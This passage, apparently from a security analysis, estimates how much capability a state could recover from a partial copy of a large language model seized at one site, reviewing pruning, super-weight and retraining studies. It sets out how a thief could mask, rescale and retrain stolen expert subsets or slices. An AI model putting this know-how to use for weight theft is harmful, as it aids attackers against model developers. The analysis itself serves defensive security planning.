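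| Experts kept per layer | 8 | 7 | 6 | 5 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro score | 44.8% | 40.2% | 35.8% | 31.4% | 27.5% |

The score falls almost linearly, by about 4.3 points per expert removed. If guessing scores 10%, the model kept half of its ability with a chosen half of its experts and 18% of its ability with a random half. When one expert was removed per layer, random removal scored 1.8 points higher than chosen removal, but Janati and colleagues treat differences under 2.2 points as noise.

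Scores on other tests followed different patterns. ARC-Challenge scores fell gradually, GSM8K scores held up until a late, steep drop, and scores on the yes-or-no test BoolQ went up and down. With half the experts kept, the best method also depended on the test. On ARC-Challenge, router sensitivity retained 2.1 points more than REAP but 1.3 points less than AIMER, the method of Liu and colleagues. On BoolQ, REAP and AIMER both retained more than router sensitivity. These comparisons combine results from different studies, so differences in testing may explain the small gaps.

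Guha Neogi, Mohammadshirazi and colleagues (2025) report a much more optimistic result for Mixtral in *Exploiting the Experts*, which studies removing experts as a way to steal a model. They kept the experts that the router used most on a given task. On three tasks from GLUE, an older language benchmark, Mixtral-8x7B scored 86.1% with all eight experts, 83.7% with four, 78.9% with two and 71.4% with one. They conclude that two experts preserve more than 90% of the original accuracy.

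GLUE is an easy test for the reduced model. One of the three tasks is to decide whether a sentence from a film review is positive or negative, and the others ask whether one piece of text follows from another or answers a question. Each task has only two or three possible labels, so guessing would average about 44%. After correcting for guessing, two experts retained 83% and one retained 65%. On MMLU-Pro, four experts retained only half. When the model summarized news articles, its score for overlap with reference summaries fell from 36.7 to 30.9 with two experts and to 25.1 with one.

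The perplexity figures are harder to believe. Guha Neogi and colleagues set the full model's perplexity to 100 and report 88.7 with four experts, 79.4 with two and 65.3 with one. They treat lower as better, which would mean that Mixtral predicts text best with seven eighths of its experts missing, although its other scores fall at every step. Elsewhere they call the same measure "knowledge retention", which would make the falling numbers losses. But then their fine-tuning would have made the model worse, since it lowered the figure from 79.4 to 71.0. They do not report the unnormalised perplexities that could show which reading is right.

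Even a real improvement in perplexity would not show that the model still worked. Jha found that a random half of Qwen3.6 had a perplexity of 4.8 on code, better than the full model's 5.4, yet scored 58 points lower on HumanEval+. When the halved model had to write its own programs, it repeated itself.

Guha Neogi and colleagues describe an attack that also assumes the thief has the whole model and can record how its router behaves before deleting any experts. They propose defending against it by training the experts to share knowledge, so that removing any expert takes away something the others need. In preliminary experiments, removing a few such experts pushed accuracy below 60%, and fine-tuning did not restore it. This is surprising, because sharing knowledge would normally make each expert easier to replace. The result needs confirmation on harder tests.

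### What the holder can still choose

A state with one site can still choose which tasks to use its experts for. It can benchmark the fragment to find the tasks that still work, probably short answers and classification, and use the fragment only for those.

One site is unlikely to hold a set of experts that leaves one subject intact and another ruined. If the developer gave the site a random half of the experts in each layer of DeepSeek-R1, drawn separately for each layer, the site would almost certainly hold between 49% and 51% of the top experts for mathematics across all 58 layers, and likewise for medicine or programming. This would change only if the developer deliberately grouped experts, for instance by storing those that the router often picks together at the same site to reduce traffic. One site might then hold something like the half that Dong and colleagues chose for mathematics.

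The state might also try to select which questions the partial model answers. Its copy of the router still has entries for the missing experts, so software could measure the share of the router's weight that goes to them on each question and reject questions where that share is high. Jha tested whether the share predicts failure, using a version of Qwen3.6 with a quarter of its experts. On the programming problems this version failed, the full model had sent only 1.0 percentage point more of its weight to the deleted experts than on the problems this version solved, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. Overall, the deleted experts' share was between 49% and 60%. For programming, running the answers and keeping those that pass their tests would be more effective. The random half of Qwen3.6 still solved 31% of the HumanEval+ problems at the first attempt.

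The holder's engineers can also decide how to weight the experts they have. Some developers train the router with the chosen experts' weights rescaled to add up to one, and others leave the weights unscaled. If the software masks the missing experts before an unscaled router calculates its weights, the remaining experts receive larger weights than they did in training. When testing chosen removal, Ali and colleagues found that keeping the original scale raised the average scores of OLMoE and DeepSeek-V2-Lite on nine tasks by 0.8 to 8.5 points. Two models trained with rescaled weights did better with rescaling at 50% removal, by 1.7 and 2.1 points. DeepSeek-V3 was also trained with rescaled weights, so the usual masking already suits it. Keeping the original scale in an unscaled model requires only the router's original entries, which the site has.

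## Experiments that remove heads and neurons from every layer

Nobody appears to have published a test of a tensor-parallel slice running alone, or of a recent language model with a random half of its heads and a random half of its neurons removed. The models in *Tensor-Parallelism with Partially Synchronized Activations* come fairly close, because their devices exchange only some of the partial sums, but they were trained with that restriction from the start.

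Most of the evidence comes from structured width pruning, which engineers use to make models smaller and faster. They remove whole heads and neurons, so the remaining matrices are smaller but otherwise ordinary. Like a slice, a pruned model keeps every layer but has fewer parts in each. The main difference is that engineers use the whole model to choose what to remove. Many methods also remove more from some layers than from others, whereas a slice loses half of every layer. Some also narrow the residual stream, which a slice keeps at full width.

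### Random removal in older models

The effect of choosing which parts to remove is clearest in BERT, a 2018 model that classifies text and has 144 heads in its standard version. *Pruning Attention Heads of Transformer Models Using A\* Search* (2021) removed heads at random in 100 trials, stopping each one when accuracy on Amazon reviews had fallen by a fixed amount. A typical trial removed about 30 heads and almost none removed more than 80, while a search for the best set removed 96. *Know What You Don't Need* (2020) removed BERT's heads at random before training it on each task. Some random selections did well and others badly, but on average random removal beat two established ways of choosing heads.

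In *What Matters In The Structured Pruning of Generative Language Models?*, Santacroce, Shen and colleagues (2023) removed only feed-forward neurons from GPT-type models. Random removal did about as well as the best established methods. They explain this by showing that those methods kept many neurons that duplicated one another. However, one of the methods scores weights by how they change during fine-tuning, so these models had a chance to adapt that a slice without fine-tuning would not have.

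A random half of the heads and neurons may therefore do no worse than a badly chosen half. As with experts, though, the best results from choosing which ones to remove set an approximate upper limit on how well a slice can perform.

### Llama-3.1-8B at half size

In *Small LLMs*, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026) halved Llama-3.1-8B in several ways and tested each smaller model before any retraining. The table gives perplexity on WikiText-2, a set of Wikipedia articles, and average accuracy on eight multiple-choice tests, where guessing would average 34.4%.

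| Version of Llama-3.1-8B | What remains | Perplexity | Average accuracy | Retained score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 32 layers, each with 32 heads and 14,336 neurons | 5.8 | 74.0% | 100% |
| FLAP | 20 heads and 6,656 neurons in every layer | 34.2 | 42.3% | 20% |
| Minitron, width | All heads, 9,216 neurons per layer, residual stream cut from 4,096 numbers to 3,072 | 182.0 | 37.9% | 9% |
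| Minitron, depth | 16 complete layers | 599.9 | 35.4% | 3% |
| SparseGPT | Everything, with half of the individual weights set to zero | 8.8 | 67.5% | 84% |

The FLAP version is the closest to a slice, which would have 16 heads and 7,168 neurons per layer. FLAP scores each neuron by multiplying how much its activation varies across sample text by the squared length of its output vector, then removes the neurons with the lowest scores. Xu and colleagues also tried FLAP at exactly the size of a slice, but rejected that version because it had a higher loss than the one with 20 heads. They do not report its accuracy.

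Much of the FLAP version's remaining performance was on SciQ, a set of easy science questions, where it scored 61.9% against 96.3% for the full model. On ARC-Challenge it scored 25.5%, no better than guessing. On the yes-or-no test BoolQ it scored 38.8%, about what a model would get by always answering "no".

SparseGPT also removes half of the weights but does far less damage. It picks individual weights from anywhere in the matrices and adjusts the others to compensate. A model can therefore still work after losing half its weights, though less easily if it loses half its heads and neurons. A fifth method, Sheared LLaMA, averaged 59.2%, but it trains the weights while deciding what to remove.

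Xu and colleagues repeated the experiment on their own model, which had the same shape as Meta's but was trained on 200 billion tokens, a small fraction of what Meta used. After FLAP halved it, this weaker model averaged 48.6%, higher than Meta's halved model, and retained 42% of its own score. Without BoolQ, their model retained 40% and Meta's retained 26%. Heavily trained models may therefore lose more of their score when halved, although perplexity rose about sixfold in both models.

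### Even and uneven cuts

A slice loses the same share of every layer, which can do more damage than cutting some layers more than others. In *SlimLLM*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2025) halved LLaMA-7B, a 2023 model, by leaving the first and last layers alone and cutting the upper layers more than the lower ones. On seven tests where guessing would average about 36%, the full model averaged 63.3% and the halved one 50.1%, a retained score of 52%. When they instead removed the same share from each layer, the average was 42.2%, a retained score of 23%, and perplexity was 66.4, compared with 37.9 for the uneven cut. That retained score is close to the 20% for the evenly cut FLAP version, although the models, tests and selection methods differ.

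Gao, Liu and colleagues (2024) used an optimiser to set how much to take from each layer in *Bypass Back-Propagation*. It kept most of the first and last layers, and most of the heads in the early layers. Even so, their halved Llama-3-8B had a perplexity of 120 and averaged 41.4% on five tests where guessing would score 35%. Four other methods gave perplexities from 146 to 841 and averages from 36.0% to 40.3%.

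Larger models seem to keep more of their performance when heads and neurons are removed. After Guo and colleagues' uneven cuts, LLaMA-13B retained 65% of its score, compared with 52% for LLaMA-7B. The leading models are far larger than either, so they might lose less than the models in these experiments did.

A head's value also depends on which other heads are present. Guo and colleagues gained 1.8 points by swapping removed heads for kept ones and checking whether the layer's combined output moved closer to the original. A slice has a fixed set of heads that nobody chose as a combination.

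### Correcting what remains

Some methods adjust the remaining weights to make up for the missing ones. SlimLLM uses linear regression. For each number in a layer's output, it finds the factor and offset that bring the halved layer closest to the full one. If $a$ is the contribution of the parts that remain and $b$ that of the missing parts, the best factor is

$$1 + \frac{\operatorname{cov}(a,b)}{\operatorname{var}(a)}$$

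In LLaMA-7B, the factors averaged about 1 throughout the model. This suggests that the kept and removed parts were nearly unrelated on average, in which case doubling a partial sum gains nothing. But the removed parts were the less important ones, so two arbitrary halves might be more alike.

The regression raised Guo and colleagues' average from 46.7% to 50.1% and took almost no computation. But it needs the full layer's output on sample text, which a state with one slice does not have. The same problem rules out the method in *Prune, Update and Trim* (2026), which refits the remaining feed-forward weights after removing neurons.

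A state could more easily copy an idea from Liu and Liu (2025). *High-Layer Attention Pruning with Rescaling* points out that removing heads changes the length of the vectors in the residual stream, and adds a scaling parameter to correct it. Someone with only a slice could try different scales and keep whichever gave the lowest perplexity on ordinary text, but the vectors would still point in the wrong direction.

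### Which abilities fail first

Salim, Rinartha and colleagues (2026), in *The Fragility and Dynamics of LLM Pruning-Recovery Steps*, removed between 10% and 70% of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a version of the model that Meta trained to follow instructions. For each weight $w$ they estimated how much the loss $L$ would change if the weight were zero:

$$I_w \approx \left| w\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial w} \right|$$

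They summed these estimates for each head and neuron and removed the lowest-scoring ones in each block, so all layers shrank together, as they would in a slice.

At 30% removal, the model's IFEval score fell from 74% to 41%, and it largely lost the ability to produce output in a required data format. Its accuracy on knowledge and reasoning questions fell more gradually and was still more than half the original at 50% removal. Salim and colleagues conclude that instruction-following fails first.

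The "more than half" figure is not corrected for guessing. Guessing alone would average about 31% on eight of the nine tests in that group, so a model could reach that figure after losing almost all of its ability.

The detailed results, apparently for the smaller Llama 3.2 3B Instruct, show that this is a real possibility:

| Heads and neurons removed | GSM8K, parts chosen using mathematics problems | GSM8K, parts chosen using books | MMLU and ARC, parts chosen using books | IFEval, parts chosen using books |
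|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.3% | 72.3% | 54.5% | 76.4% |
| 10% | 70.8% | 18.7% | 50.5% | 70.2% |
| 30% | 50.6% | 4.2% | 36.8% | 53.2% |
| 50% | 19.6% | 1.5% | 28.3% | 28.1% |

With 50% of the heads and neurons removed, the average score on MMLU and ARC was 52% of its original level, but the retained score, which corrects for guessing, was only 11%. With 30% removed, the retained score was 40%, while IFEval, which was not corrected for guessing, was at 70% of its original level. Instruction-following therefore did not clearly fail before knowledge in this model. When the calibration text was books, arithmetic failed first, with the GSM8K score falling by about three quarters after 10% of the heads and neurons were removed.

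Many of the answers were repetitive as well as wrong. When asked to work out a person's age, a model with half its parts wrote a long string of repeated additions and arrived at 9 instead of 32. Salim and colleagues used software to flag an answer as broken if it compressed unusually well or if one three-word sequence made up more than half of it. On GSM8K, the share of broken answers rose from 0.3% in the full model to 27% at half size. On IFEval, it reached 50% to 70%, whichever text they had used to choose the parts.

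They argue that much of the lost accuracy comes from a failure to respond coherently rather than a loss of knowledge. This is only partly convincing, because about 30% of the failures on GSM8K at half size were broken answers and the rest were coherent but wrong.

### Removing half of the heads alone

Most of the weights missing from a slice are in neurons, but losing the heads alone may be enough to ruin it. In *Magnitude Profile Pruning*, Dewage, Pensky and colleagues (2026) removed up to half of the heads from five models and kept every neuron, which cut the total weights by only 7% to 16%. The table shows perplexity on WikiText-2 with half of the heads removed. The full Llama and Mistral models have perplexities below 10.

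| How they chose the heads | OPT-6.7B | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated effect on the loss | not reported | 48 | 54 |
| Size of weights and their inputs | 406 | 20,009 | 553 |
| SparseGPT score, adapted to heads | 2,034 | 1,870 | 872 |
| Unusually large weights only | 152 | 7,227 | 1,072 |

The last row shows Dewage and colleagues' own method, which keeps heads whose weights are more than two standard deviations larger than average and needs no sample text. Raising the threshold to 2.5 lowered Llama's perplexity from 7,227 to 283 but raised Mistral's from 1,072 to 2,479. Perplexity evidently depends heavily on which half of the heads is kept. The table has no random baseline, so it does not show what perplexity an arbitrary half would give.

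The comparison with a slice is also imperfect because Dewage and colleagues ranked the heads of all layers together, so some layers could lose nearly all their heads while others lost few. A slice would keep half the heads in each layer, which might work better, but it would also lack half the neurons.

*NIRVANA* (2025) likewise reports that heads hold more critical information than neurons. This matters for the comparison with expert parallelism because an expert subset usually has all of its heads.

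### SliceGPT

Ashkboos, Croci and colleagues introduced SliceGPT in 2024 and reported that Llama 2 70B kept 99% of its average score on standard tests after losing a quarter of its weights. The method narrows the residual stream and keeps every head and neuron, so despite its name it does not produce a slice in the sense used here.

It relies on the fact that rotating the residual stream does not change what a transformer computes. Engineers first move the norms' weights into the neighbouring matrices, so that each norm only rescales a vector according to its length. A rotation $Q$ leaves lengths unchanged. If the stream carries $rQ$ instead of $r$, the engineers can replace every matrix $A$ that reads from it by $Q^{\top}A$ and every matrix $B$ that writes to it by $BQ$. Each head and neuron then receives the same input as before:

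$$(rQ)(Q^{\top}A) = rA$$

Next, the engineers run the full model on sample text, collect the vectors $X$ in the residual stream and compute the eigenvectors of $X^{\top}X$. The eigenvectors are perpendicular, and each one's eigenvalue measures how much of the vectors' total squared length lies along it. The engineers rotate the stream so that each coordinate corresponds to one eigenvector, ordered from largest eigenvalue to smallest. Finally, they delete the coordinates with the smallest eigenvalues, along with the matching rows and columns of the weight matrices. Each block gets its own rotation, and small extra matrices convert between them.

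Suppose the stream had only two numbers and the vectors were (3, 3), (5, 5) and (−2, −2). Deleting the second number would remove half of each vector's squared length. Rotating the vectors by 45 degrees would make them about (4.2, 0), (7.1, 0) and (−2.8, 0), so deleting the second number would then lose nothing.

Under tensor parallelism, one site keeps the residual stream at full width but has only half of the terms that the layers add to it. Rotating the stream changes the coordinates of those sums but cannot supply the missing terms. A developer can reorder the neurons but cannot rotate them to pack the useful ones into one half, because each neuron applies its non-linear function separately, and $f(XAR)$ does not generally equal $f(XA)R$ for a rotation $R$. Heads have a similar restriction because each one assigns its own weights to the earlier tokens.

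The rotation also has to be computed from vectors produced by running the whole model. If a state ran only its slice on sample text, the vectors would already contain the slice's errors, and cutting the stream would only make the fragment smaller.

SliceGPT's losses are large at 50%. In Gao and colleagues' tests, Llama-3-8B had a perplexity of 184 after SliceGPT removed 30% of the model and 841 after it removed 50%, the worst of the five methods. Llama-2-13B had lower perplexities, 30 and 87.

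### Super weights

Averages over heads and neurons can hide the importance of a few individual weights. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024) found in *The Super Weight in Large Language Models* that setting a single "super weight" to zero can destroy a model's ability to generate text, raising perplexity about a thousandfold and lowering accuracy to the level of guessing. LLaMA-7B has one super weight. According to Apple's *The Super Weight*, removing thousands of other unusually large weights, some of them larger than the super weight, does much less harm.

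A super weight is one number in the output vector of one neuron. When that neuron is strongly active, the weight adds a very large value to one position of the residual stream, and later layers depend on that value. The super experts that Su and colleagues found contain weights of the same kind.

Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026), in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, repeated the test on five models, using the positions that Yu and colleagues had identified:

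| Model | Weights set to zero | Perplexity, before and after | ARC-Easy, before and after | Retained score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | 2 | 13.1, 47,951 | 60.6%, 27.0% | 6% |
| OLMo-7B | 2 | 9.6, 42,024 | 73.3%, 60.5% | 73% |
| Phi-3-mini | 6 | 9.5, 3,543 | 81.9%, 34.3% | 16% |
| Mistral-7B | 1 | 8.1, too large to compute | 80.3%, 25.6% | 1% |
| Llama-3-8B | 3 | 7.4, too large to compute | 80.8%, 25.1% | 0% |

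OLMo-7B still answered most ARC-Easy questions correctly even though its perplexity had risen more than 4,000-fold. Here too, a multiple-choice test did not reveal most of the damage.

Subramanian and colleagues zeroed the two largest weights in five other models, including Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B, and saw no effect. They take this as evidence that not all models have super weights, but they did not search these five for spikes in activations, which is how Yu and colleagues find super weights. *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs* (2025) reports that masking a few critical neurons in the instruction-tuned version of one of the five, Llama-3.2-3B, left it writing repetitive, meaningless text. Llama-3.2-3B therefore probably has essential parts that the search by weight size missed.

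Tensor parallelism keeps neurons whole, so each super weight and its neuron are at only one site. Llama-3-8B has three super weights. If they belonged to the same neuron, one site would have all three. If they belonged to different neurons and the developer assigned each neuron to a site at random, there would be a 25% chance that one of the two sites had all three, the same as for Qwen3's three super experts.

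The site without Mistral's super weight would have a broken model even if it had all the other weights, while the site with it would still lack half of the rest. Pruning methods that measure activations tend to keep neurons with extreme outputs, so the scores for halved models in this section probably apply to the site with the super weight.

A missing super weight may be easy to replace, however. *Superweight Surgery*, a forum post, describes deleting one from OLMo-1B and then training a small patch to a single row of the matrix, using an ordinary processor without a graphics chip. The patch recovered about 93% of the lost performance. It spread the work over many other weights instead of recreating the missing one. Subramanian and colleagues also got better results from training changes spread across a layer. When they trained only the super weights and other very large weights of the intact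 OLMo-1B, its ARC-Easy score fell to the level of guessing, while a small adjustment to the whole of each feed-forward output matrix raised it from 60.7% to 68.8%.

Both experiments used models that were otherwise complete, and nobody appears to have tried such a patch on a model that also lacks half of its heads and neurons. A developer could also keep the super weights at its own site, as it could with super experts. In OLMo-1B, the same nine positions produced the largest spikes on all 1,000 text samples that Subramanian and colleagues tried, so a short test would find them.

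## Retraining a fragment compared with training a new model

A state that seizes a site can train the model fragment it finds there. Even a fragment that outputs nonsense is valuable if it learns faster than a new model would. The saving is the share of training tokens the state avoids by starting from the fragment instead of random weights. The developer's original training isn't subtracted from this saving, because the state didn't do that training.

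### Llama-3.1-8B, halved and retrained

Xu and colleagues, whose halved Llama models did badly before any retraining, also measured how quickly those models recover. They took their own version of Llama-3.1-8B, trained on 200 billion tokens, cut it down with six methods, and retrained each result on another 50 billion. For comparison, they trained new models of the same reduced shapes, some on the same 50 billion tokens and some on all 250 billion. Accuracy is the average over the same eight multiple-choice tests as before, where guessing would score 34.4%.

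| Method | What it removes | Perplexity: new, 50B tokens | Perplexity: halved, then 50B | Perplexity: new, 250B | Accuracy: new, 50B | Accuracy: halved, then 50B | Accuracy: new, 250B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLAP | Heads and neurons | 11.34 | 7.97 | 8.82 | 57.7% | 66.5% | 65.1% |
| Sheared LLaMA | Neurons and part of the residual stream | 11.28 | 8.63 | 8.85 | 58.4% | 65.9% | 65.3% |
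| Minitron, width | Neurons and part of the residual stream | 11.17 | 9.01 | 8.69 | 59.9% | 66.3% | 67.5% |
| Minitron, depth | Whole layers | 10.77 | 9.41 | 9.01 | 60.7% | 64.4% | 66.2% |
| Wanda | Single weights | 10.66 | 8.37 | 8.57 | 61.6% | 68.1% | 67.2% |
| SparseGPT | Single weights | 10.47 | 8.44 | 8.59 | 61.9% | 67.5% | 66.3% |

The halved model beat the new one under every method when each got 50 billion tokens of training. Results were mixed against new models trained on 250 billion tokens. Xu and colleagues conclude that a model trained from scratch for long enough can match one that has lost whole components, while a model that has lost scattered single weights keeps some advantage.

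FLAP is an exception to that conclusion. Its halved model stayed ahead of the new model that had trained on five times as many tokens. FLAP matters most here because this halved model, with 20 heads and 6,656 neurons in every layer, is the closest to a slice.

Xu and colleagues also halved Meta's released Llama-3.1-8B, which Meta had trained on about 15 trillion tokens. This case is more realistic because a state would be seizing a finished or nearly finished model. The table gives average accuracy, with perplexity in brackets, for models of the FLAP shape.

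| Training tokens | New model | Half of the 200B-token model | Half of Meta's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 billion | 48.0% (19.1) | 64.4% (8.5) | 66.3% (8.3) |
| 30 billion | 54.3% (12.7) | 66.1% (8.2) | 67.5% (8.0) |
| 50 billion | 57.8% (11.3) | 67.0% (8.0) | 68.3% (7.8) |
| 250 billion | 65.2% (8.8) | 69.6% (7.4) | 69.4% (7.3) |
| 500 billion | 66.9% (8.3) | 70.7% (6.4) | 72.1% (6.3) |

(The 50-billion-token scores differ slightly from those in the previous table because Xu and colleagues report two sets of figures for these runs.)

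Half of Meta's model, retrained on 10 billion tokens, reached the same perplexity as a new model trained on 500 billion, so it needed 98% fewer tokens. Before retraining, the half kept only 20% of the full model's margin over guessing. This rose to 81% after 10 billion tokens and 95% after 500 billion. By the formula $C = 6ND$, training a model with 4.5 billion weights on 10 billion tokens takes about $2.7 \times 10^{20}$ operations, roughly 1/2,700 of the number Meta used to train the original.

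How many training tokens retraining saves depends on the measure used. In average accuracy, the same model, retrained on 10 billion tokens, falls between the new models trained on 250 billion and 500 billion. If accuracy rises evenly with each doubling of tokens, it matches a new model trained on about 390 billion, a saving of 97%. In loss on unseen text of the kind used for training, it matches a new model trained on only about 140 billion tokens, a saving of 93%.

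The fragment's lead over a new model shrinks as both train for longer. For the half of Meta's model, the lead was 18.3 points at 10 billion tokens, 10.5 at 50 billion and 4.2 at 250 billion. It rose slightly to 5.2 points at 500 billion, but Xu and colleagues ran each configuration only once, so a difference of a point may be noise. A smaller lead in points doesn't necessarily mean a smaller saving in tokens, because the new model needs more training to gain each further point. It gained 9.8 points between 10 and 50 billion tokens, but only 1.7 between 250 and 500 billion.

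### Four and eight sites

With more sites, each fragment is smaller and should give a smaller head start. Xu and colleagues tested this with the two Minitron methods. They removed between 50% and 81% of their own model, which had been trained on 200 billion tokens, and again retrained on 50 billion tokens. The table matches the pruned models to site counts by size, assuming each slice includes full vocabulary tables.

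| Sites | Nominal share removed | Weights left, depth and width versions | Lead over a new model, layers removed | Lead over a new model, layers narrowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 4.5 and 4.5 billion | 3.7 points | 6.4 points |
| 4 | 62.5% | 2.8 and 3.1 billion | 1.2 points | 8.0 points |
| 8 | 75% | 1.9 and 2.0 billion | 0.7 points | 5.0 points |
| More than 8 | 81.3% | 1.5 and 1.5 billion | −0.2 points | 5.1 points |

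The paper's summary states that the advantage nearly vanishes at the highest ratio, but this is true only of the models that lost whole layers. At 81% removal, those models had two of their 32 layers left and did almost no better than a new model trained from random weights. The narrowed models kept all 32 layers and were still about five points ahead of a new model.

The narrowed models are the better guide to a slice because both keep every layer. The match is imperfect, since Minitron's width method keeps all the heads and narrows the residual stream, while a slice at one of eight sites has four heads per layer and a full-width stream. The figures are also uneven, as the narrowed model with 3.1 billion weights ended with a lower perplexity than the one with 4.5 billion (8.6 against 9.0). That is hard to explain except by differences in how well the training runs went.

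If the developer also divides the vocabulary tables, the four-site slice belongs in the 75% row, and the eight-site slice is smaller than anything Xu and colleagues tested.

### Starting from parts that nobody chose

FLAP chooses which heads and neurons to keep, while nobody chooses those in a slice. This can make a large difference before retraining but may make less afterwards.

When Xu and colleagues applied Minitron's width method to their own model, the result was the worst-damaged model in the study, with a perplexity of 36,762 on WikiText-2 and an average accuracy of 33.5%, slightly below guessing. The FLAP version of the same model started with a perplexity of 57 and an accuracy of 48.6%. After 50 billion tokens of retraining, the Minitron version reached 66.3% accuracy and the FLAP version 66.5%. The damage just after a cut is therefore a poor predictor of how well a model can perform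 after retraining, and a slice that initially produces gibberish could still be a good starting point.

Xu, Chen and colleagues tested arbitrary selection directly on image models in *Initializing Models with Larger Ones* (2023). They filled a small model with weights taken from a larger one, without checking which weights were important. The larger model was a vision transformer with 22 million weights. The smaller one had 5 million, with the same number of layers but half the width and half the heads. They then trained the small model on CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 categories.

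| Starting weights of the small model | Accuracy on CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|
| Random numbers | 72.3% |
| Evenly spaced positions in the larger model | 81.4% |
| One consecutive block of positions | 81.6% |
| Random positions, the same ones in every matrix | 81.7% |
| Random positions, different ones in each matrix | 77.4% |

The choice of positions made no real difference, provided the same ones were used everywhere. They have to match because layers pass information to each other through the residual stream. If one layer writes a feature of the image to position 5, a later layer may read it from there. If the small model inherits position 5 from the first layer but position 8 from the later one, the later layer's weights multiply the wrong numbers. Mismatched positions can also pair one neuron's input weights with another neuron's output weights.

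A tensor-parallel slice avoids both problems. It keeps every dimension of the residual stream, and the usual cut leaves each neuron and head whole. The slice can hold differently numbered neurons in each layer, because neuron 40 in one layer has no special connection with neuron 40 in the next. An expert subset is also consistent, as long as the engineers keep each expert matched to its entry in the router.

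The gains were much smaller when training data was plentiful. On ImageNet-1K, the largest of the nine datasets, the inherited weights raised accuracy from 73.9% to 75.6%, while on a small set of pet photographs they raised it from 25.0% to 68.6%. Language models train on far more data than either, so the size of the benefit doesn't apply to them. The finding that arbitrary parts did as well as evenly spaced ones is more likely to apply to language models, but nobody appears to have published a test of retraining one from a random half of both its heads and its neurons.

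### Reasoning returns later than fluency

All eight accuracy tests in the Llama study are multiple choice, which can hide a loss of reasoning ability. Qin (2026), in *Is 2:4 Sparsity Still Worth It?*, also measured arithmetic. In 2:4 sparsity, engineers keep at most two of every four neighbouring weights, a pattern that Nvidia's chips can process faster. Newer chips use a variant for 4-bit numbers that keeps or drops weights in adjacent pairs. Qin applied both patterns to Llama-3.1-8B and retrained on 1 billion tokens, with the full model as a teacher. Qin compared the results with Sparse-Llama, a public 2:4 model retrained on 13 billion tokens.

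| Version of Llama-3.1-8B | Retraining tokens | Perplexity | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | None | 6.31 | 60.0% |
| 2:4 | 1 billion | 8.19 | 30.0% |
| 2:4, Sparse-Llama | 13 billion | 8.13 | 61.2% |
| Pairs | 1 billion | 9.41 | 16.0% |

Qin's 2:4 model and Sparse-Llama have almost the same perplexity, but Sparse-Llama solves twice as many problems. Perplexity and problem-solving differ even more for the paired pattern when the model also runs in 4-bit numbers. Cutting the model raised perplexity from 7.0 to 108.8 and lowered its GSM8K score from 46% to 2%. Retraining then brought perplexity down to 10.2, reversing 97% of the increase, but raised the GSM8K score only to 13.2%, recovering about a quarter of the loss.

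GSM8K accuracy jumped during the first 250 million tokens and then barely moved, while perplexity kept improving. Reasoning did return in Sparse-Llama, but its retraining used both more data and different data, so the comparison doesn't show which was responsible. Qin tested on only 250 problems, but a 30-point gap is too large to be chance.

A slice would probably take longer to retrain than these models, because a 2:4 model keeps some of the weights of every neuron and head, and Qin could use the full model as a teacher. The savings of 93% to 98% for the halved Llama may therefore be accurate for short factual answers but too high for arithmetic or programming.

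The choice of training text matters too. *PASER* (He, Yin and colleagues, 2025) repaired pruned models with 4% to 20% of a standard set of instructions and outperformed conventional selection methods. It selects the examples on which the pruned and original models disagree most, so it needs the original. A state with only a fragment would have to find the weak subjects by testing the fragment on benchmarks, which is cruder but not difficult.

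### Repairing an expert subset

Before retraining, a subset of experts does better on easy tests than on hard ones. DeepSeek-V3 kept most of its multiple-choice score with every second expert masked, but R1 and V3-0324 failed at competition mathematics when they kept only a random half of their experts. Retraining would mainly have to restore the ability to write long, correct answers.

The remaining experts can't simply replace the missing ones. Ali and colleagues removed half the experts from a DeepSeek model, 832 of them, and searched for a remaining expert whose rescaled output would predict each removed expert's output. Even with a lenient threshold, they found a match for only three of them. In another model, Moonlight, they found none. The search method worked, since it found all 24 rescaled copies of removed experts that they had planted among the remaining ones.

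*GEAR$^2$* (2026) reports more encouraging results. Its method compensates for missing experts by reusing the outputs of experts already running for the same token and adding a small correction trained for 64 steps. It beat REAP in every setting on five models with 16 to 106 billion weights. These results don't necessarily conflict with the less encouraging ones, because reusing several outputs together may restore roughly the right size and direction of a layer's update without reproducing what any missing expert computed. The tests covered understanding and reasoning but not open-ended writing, where the missing computation would matter more.

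Some other repairs are very cheap for an engineer who has the whole model:

| Repair | Experts kept | Training | Part played by the full model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jha, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 25% | 1,863 exchanges, under three hours on one device | Wrote the answers |
| SlimWise | 50% | 100 million tokens | Supplied token probabilities and read the start of each text |

Jha kept only a quarter of the experts, chosen for programming, which lowered the model's HumanEval+ score by 10.3 points. Training then recovered most of that loss by changing the router and slightly adjusting attention and the shared expert, 0.86% of the weights in total. It left the routed experts unchanged. A model can therefore regain much of one skill by learning to use its remaining experts differently. The router needs retraining because, as *Is Retraining-Free Enough?* (2026) points out, most tokens in a pruned model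 get a mixture of original picks and substitutes, a combination that did not occur during the router's training.

*SlimWise* (2026) also trained only the parts that run on every token, such as the shared expert, the router and the norms. But in that system the full model reads the prompt and passes its intermediate results to the reduced model, which only generates the answer. A state with one site would have to use the reduced model both to read the prompt and to generate the answer.

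The state could still copy Jha's approach by using answers from another capable model, such as an open one, or answers from the original model that users had saved. With another model's answers, the fragment would be learning that model's habits, and nobody has measured how much slower that is. A general fine-tune may achieve less. In *Reasoning Again with a Quarter of the Experts* (2026), Hyeon and Do found that a short one recovers about a third of what a model loses when engineers remove or merge experts. They also tried restarting failed replies with a new random seed, which needs no training and suits tasks where software can check the answer.

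### Longer training of reduced expert models

The closest counterpart to the Llama study is *SlimQwen* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), by the team behind Alibaba's Qwen models. The team cut Qwen3-Next from 80 billion weights to 23 billion by removing a quarter of the layers, narrowing the residual stream by a quarter and merging each layer's 512 experts into 256. They then trained the smaller model on 120 billion tokens and compared it with a new model of the same shape.

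| Model | Teacher | MMLU | GSM8K | EvalPlus (programming) | Average of eight tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full model, 80 billion weights | – | 85.2% | 90.1% | 74.1% | 82.7% |
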